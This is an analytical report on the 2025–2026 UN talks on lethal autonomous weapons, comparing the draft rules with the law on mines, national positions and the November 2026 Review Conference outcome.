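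The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of comments. He was still rewriting paragraphs on Thursday 3 September 2026. The next afternoon he suspended the meeting until 7.30 that evening, and delegates adopted the report that night.

### Limits on duration, area and targets

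The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains several measures that would affect weapons left to act later. Governments kept changing the text for more than eight months afterwards, so this version shows what they were considering then, not what they finally agreed. Most of the measures resemble existing rules on mines, though the mine rules are usually more exact.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Nearest rule on mines | Main difference |
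|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines designed for a person to set off | The draft rules out no particular kind of military target |
| Limit the duration | The 1996 protocol sets 30 days for most scattered anti-personnel mines | The draft gives no number of days |
| Limit the area, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter | Armies must fence and guard some minefields, and record others | The draft confines the weapon but does not require anyone to keep civilians out |
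| Limit the number of engagements | None, because a mine normally fires once | A limit would mean something only for a whole minefield |
| Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism | The 1996 protocol requires both self-destruction and a backup for scattered anti-personnel mines | One mechanism is enough, and the draft sets no failure rate |

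On the last measure, the draft is closer to the 1980 mine rules, which also accepted either a timer or a remote control, than to the 1996 rules. The December wording would allow a mine with a radio switch and no timer, even if an enemy could jam the radio the next day. It would also allow a mine with a 15-day timer and no switch, although nobody could stop it if villagers came home on the third day.

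The draft introduced these measures with "should", which made them recommendations, but its prohibitions were firmer. One forbade the use of a LAWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The engineer's mine on the footpath would be hard to justify under that test, because nobody could anticipate on Monday who would be walking there on Thursday. But humanitarian law already prohibits weapons and attacks whose effects an army cannot limit, so this prohibition mostly emphasizes existing law and adds little protection.

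### What changed before the report was adopted

The December draft would have had states restrict these weapons to "military objects". That phrase is imprecise, since the treaty term is "military objective", which can include a bridge or a bus while troops are using it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC treats the phrase as a restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, and objects to its removal from the July 2026 draft. The ICRC warns that, without this restriction, a weapon could strike a bus that had carried soldiers but had since returned to civilian use.

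The chair removed another paragraph on 3 September. The December version said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. This paragraph was the part of the text most like the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the same activities, and had a similar exception for the minimum number needed for training. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations found "shall" too much like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, but neither blocked the text over it.

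A smaller change on the same day may matter more to soldiers. The December draft called on states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair reasoned that nobody can guarantee understanding, and asked only that the weapon be understandable. The American soldiers who placed the XM204 mine badly in the 2022 trials could have understood it with better training. Those trials might therefore have met the new wording but not the old.

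The wording on control also seems to have shifted. In December the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Turkey, just before the report was adopted, and the chair, presenting it a week after the session, both spoke of "control and human judgment". If the report uses that order, "human" describes only the judgement, and a state could argue that a timer or a geographic limit supplies the control. Both statements come from automatic transcripts, and neither speaker drew this conclusion.

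At that presentation, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The chair called the outcome "monumental" and pointed out that every delegation had made concessions. He said the agreed elements contain a description of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations based on humanitarian law, a requirement of control and human judgement with measures to carry it out, steps to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

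### Does the description cover mines?

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the elements cover. In December the draft described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A later version that Sari quotes keeps the same three verbs. The December draft included weapons that destroy objects without killing anyone, so the word "lethal" does not exclude anti-tank mines.

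Before the report was adopted on 4 September, the chair put the group's understanding of paragraph 25 on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the paragraph depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which evidently excludes weapons from the description when people have already chosen what to hit. He said such a group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of targets, and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the system is still a LAWS.

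That explanation closes a large loophole. The Pentagon has long used a similar phrase to define semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Without the chair's explanation, an army might have argued that "all tanks on this road" was a group its commander had selected, and that nearly any mine or loitering munition was therefore outside the text. But a sensor-fuzed shell fired at an enemy column that the commander has seen and identified might still fall outside the description, even though the shell picks the individual tank.

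A mine that classifies vehicles, such as the Russian PTKM-1R, fits the description well, because the mine and its submunition find a vehicle by themselves and nobody chooses which one. This reading is an inference from the wording and the chair's explanation, which did not mention mines.

The pressure mine on the footpath is harder to classify. The ICRC's position paper counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and lists weight among the signals that can trigger such a weapon. Sari's view that a mine merely reacts to its victim suggests that it isn't autonomous. The chair's emphasis on capability doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether a spring is capable of identifying anything.

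The text also leaves room for governments to exclude mines later. The December draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Turkey's statement on 4 September indicates that paragraph 25 still left future understandings open. Governments could argue for excluding mines because separate rules already cover them. That argument would be weak for the most advanced anti-vehicle mines, because the 1996 protocol sets no numerical limits for them and does not address classifiers.

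### The American exclusion of mines

The United States has already excluded mines from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in its weapons. The text reproduced by the research institute CNAS (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", but not to mines. Sari (2026) still cites the version of 25 January 2023.

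The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, although Lundgren and Wood observe that land mines meet its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The exclusion is therefore better evidence of how the Pentagon divides weapons among its policies than of a belief that a person decides when a mine fires. It made more sense when nearly all mines had simple fuzes. If the Pentagon treats the XM204 as a mine, the weapon avoids the directive's requirements despite its radar, acoustic and seismic sensors, while a drone with a comparable classifier does not.

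Excluded mines are still subject to other rules. Hegseth's interim policy of December 2025 requires both self-destruction and a self-deactivation backup, which is stricter than the "and/or" in the Geneva draft. But the policy is written around timers and does not address how often a classifier mistakes an excavator for a tank.

The table compares the three approaches. The entries for paragraph 25 are inferences from the chair's explanation, and the last column assumes that the United States owned the weapon.

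| Weapon | Paragraph 25 | ICRC's definition | US directive of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching for radars | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered, as semi-autonomous |
| Mine that classifies vehicles | Probably covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Pressure mine | Disputed | Covered | Excluded |

### The ICRC's proposed bans and limits

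The ICRC wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, scale and area, and confine them to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require effective human supervision and timely deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction.

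It argues that armies already observe many of these limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. This is a good response to the complaint that the limits are impractical for a ship's missile defences, but it is less helpful for mines, which armies buy largely because nobody has to supervise them.

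The ICRC's August working paper draws on mine law for its proposed ban on targeting people. The ban would prohibit states from developing or using a LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or any other weapon with a target profile that represents people. The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words, but it mentions only design, whereas the ICRC's text covers a weapon "designed or used" in this way. An army that placed a tripwire-fuzed anti-tank mine where people on foot would set it off might therefore break the proposed rule, even if the mine was designed only for use against tanks.

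If paragraph 25 covers simple mines, a state that accepted the proposal would give up the use of anti-personnel mines, whether or not it belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland, which plans to acquire almost 15 million of them, could not both join such a protocol and carry out its plan. Neither the ICRC's paper nor the chair's statement mentions this consequence explicitly, but it gives governments that recently left the mine treaty a strong reason to seek an exclusion for mines or to oppose the ban.

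The ICRC supports the ban for reasons beyond the risk to civilians. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not also endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers. It is also concerned that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. The group left the ban out of the July draft, but the ICRC still urged governments to adopt that draft as a basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly asked states to adopt the text as it stood or in a stronger form.

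### Why some states want a treaty and others do not

Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol immediately. It argued that without common rules each government would interpret the law in its own way, and that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the disputes left from the last week. Switzerland called the 3 September draft the minimum it could accept, and wanted to keep a structure that prohibits some weapons and regulates the rest. South Korea, whose border guns raised the question of autonomous fire two decades ago, was ready to accept that draft unchanged.

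Several supporters of the text stressed that it was not a treaty. France said the group had no mandate to negotiate one, and Portugal thought this gave delegates more flexibility. The September consensus is therefore weak evidence that the same governments would accept the same words as binding law.

Russia told the November conference's preparatory committee that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that such weapons could significantly reduce harm. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. It supported a new mandate for the group, as a place for discussion.

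For years the United States argued that the group did not need a working definition, because humanitarian law applies to the use of any weapon. In a 2024 submission to the UN, however, it acknowledged that the lack of agreement on which weapons were under discussion had led to differing views about the outcome. It also used the submission to promote a political declaration with ten measures for military uses of AI, an approach that does not require a treaty. In the talks, it has also argued that autonomous functions can carry out a commander's intentions more accurately.

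The CCW's own history weakens the claim that existing law is enough. General humanitarian law already applied to mines, but it set no limit on how many days a scattered mine could stay live or how many could fail to destroy themselves, so governments wrote those limits into a protocol. Russia and the United States can still reply that timers are simple to regulate, but that a fixed rule on classifiers might soon be obsolete or might prohibit a weapon that protects civilians better than the alternatives.

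Turkey gave the most detailed reasons on the record. Before joining the consensus, it stated that the elements created no new obligations and that "must" in the text reflected only the duties each state already had. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want to be seen as accepting that the paragraphs reflect customary law. It also opposed any reading that would require states to share source code or training data, or limit legitimate research and industry. It did not think the group's work should be a step towards a binding instrument.

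Turkey and Austria joined the same consensus but appear to read the text differently. Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and denied that the text requires constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, a commander could set a delayed-effect weapon's area, target profile and timer on Monday, and it could fire on Thursday without anyone checking again. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, which suggests a stricter reading.

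### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members meet every five years to review it. Before the conference of 16 to 20 November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The conference ran over into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and members agreed to less than the three groups or Guterres had wanted.

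News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". According to RTS, most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one.

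The choice of verb may make little difference to the daily work, since delegates argued over the elements line by line even when their mandate was only to "formulate" them. But it will matter at the end, when a government that does not want a treaty can point out that it never agreed to negotiate one.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention, at a time of growing civilian casualties. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that a General Assembly committee had approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The Assembly can pass such a resolution by majority but cannot oblige the states that voted against it to negotiate.

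Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armies were already using the technology. Coyle objected that the mandate did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just its elements, but any state can still block consensus in 2028.

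A protocol would also take years to have any effect. Governments adopted the revised mines protocol in May 1996, and it came into force 31 months later. If they adopted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and ratified it at the same pace, it would come into force in about June 2031, and only for the states that accepted it. States that already owned such weapons might ask for extra time to comply, like the nine years the 1996 protocol allowed for existing mines.
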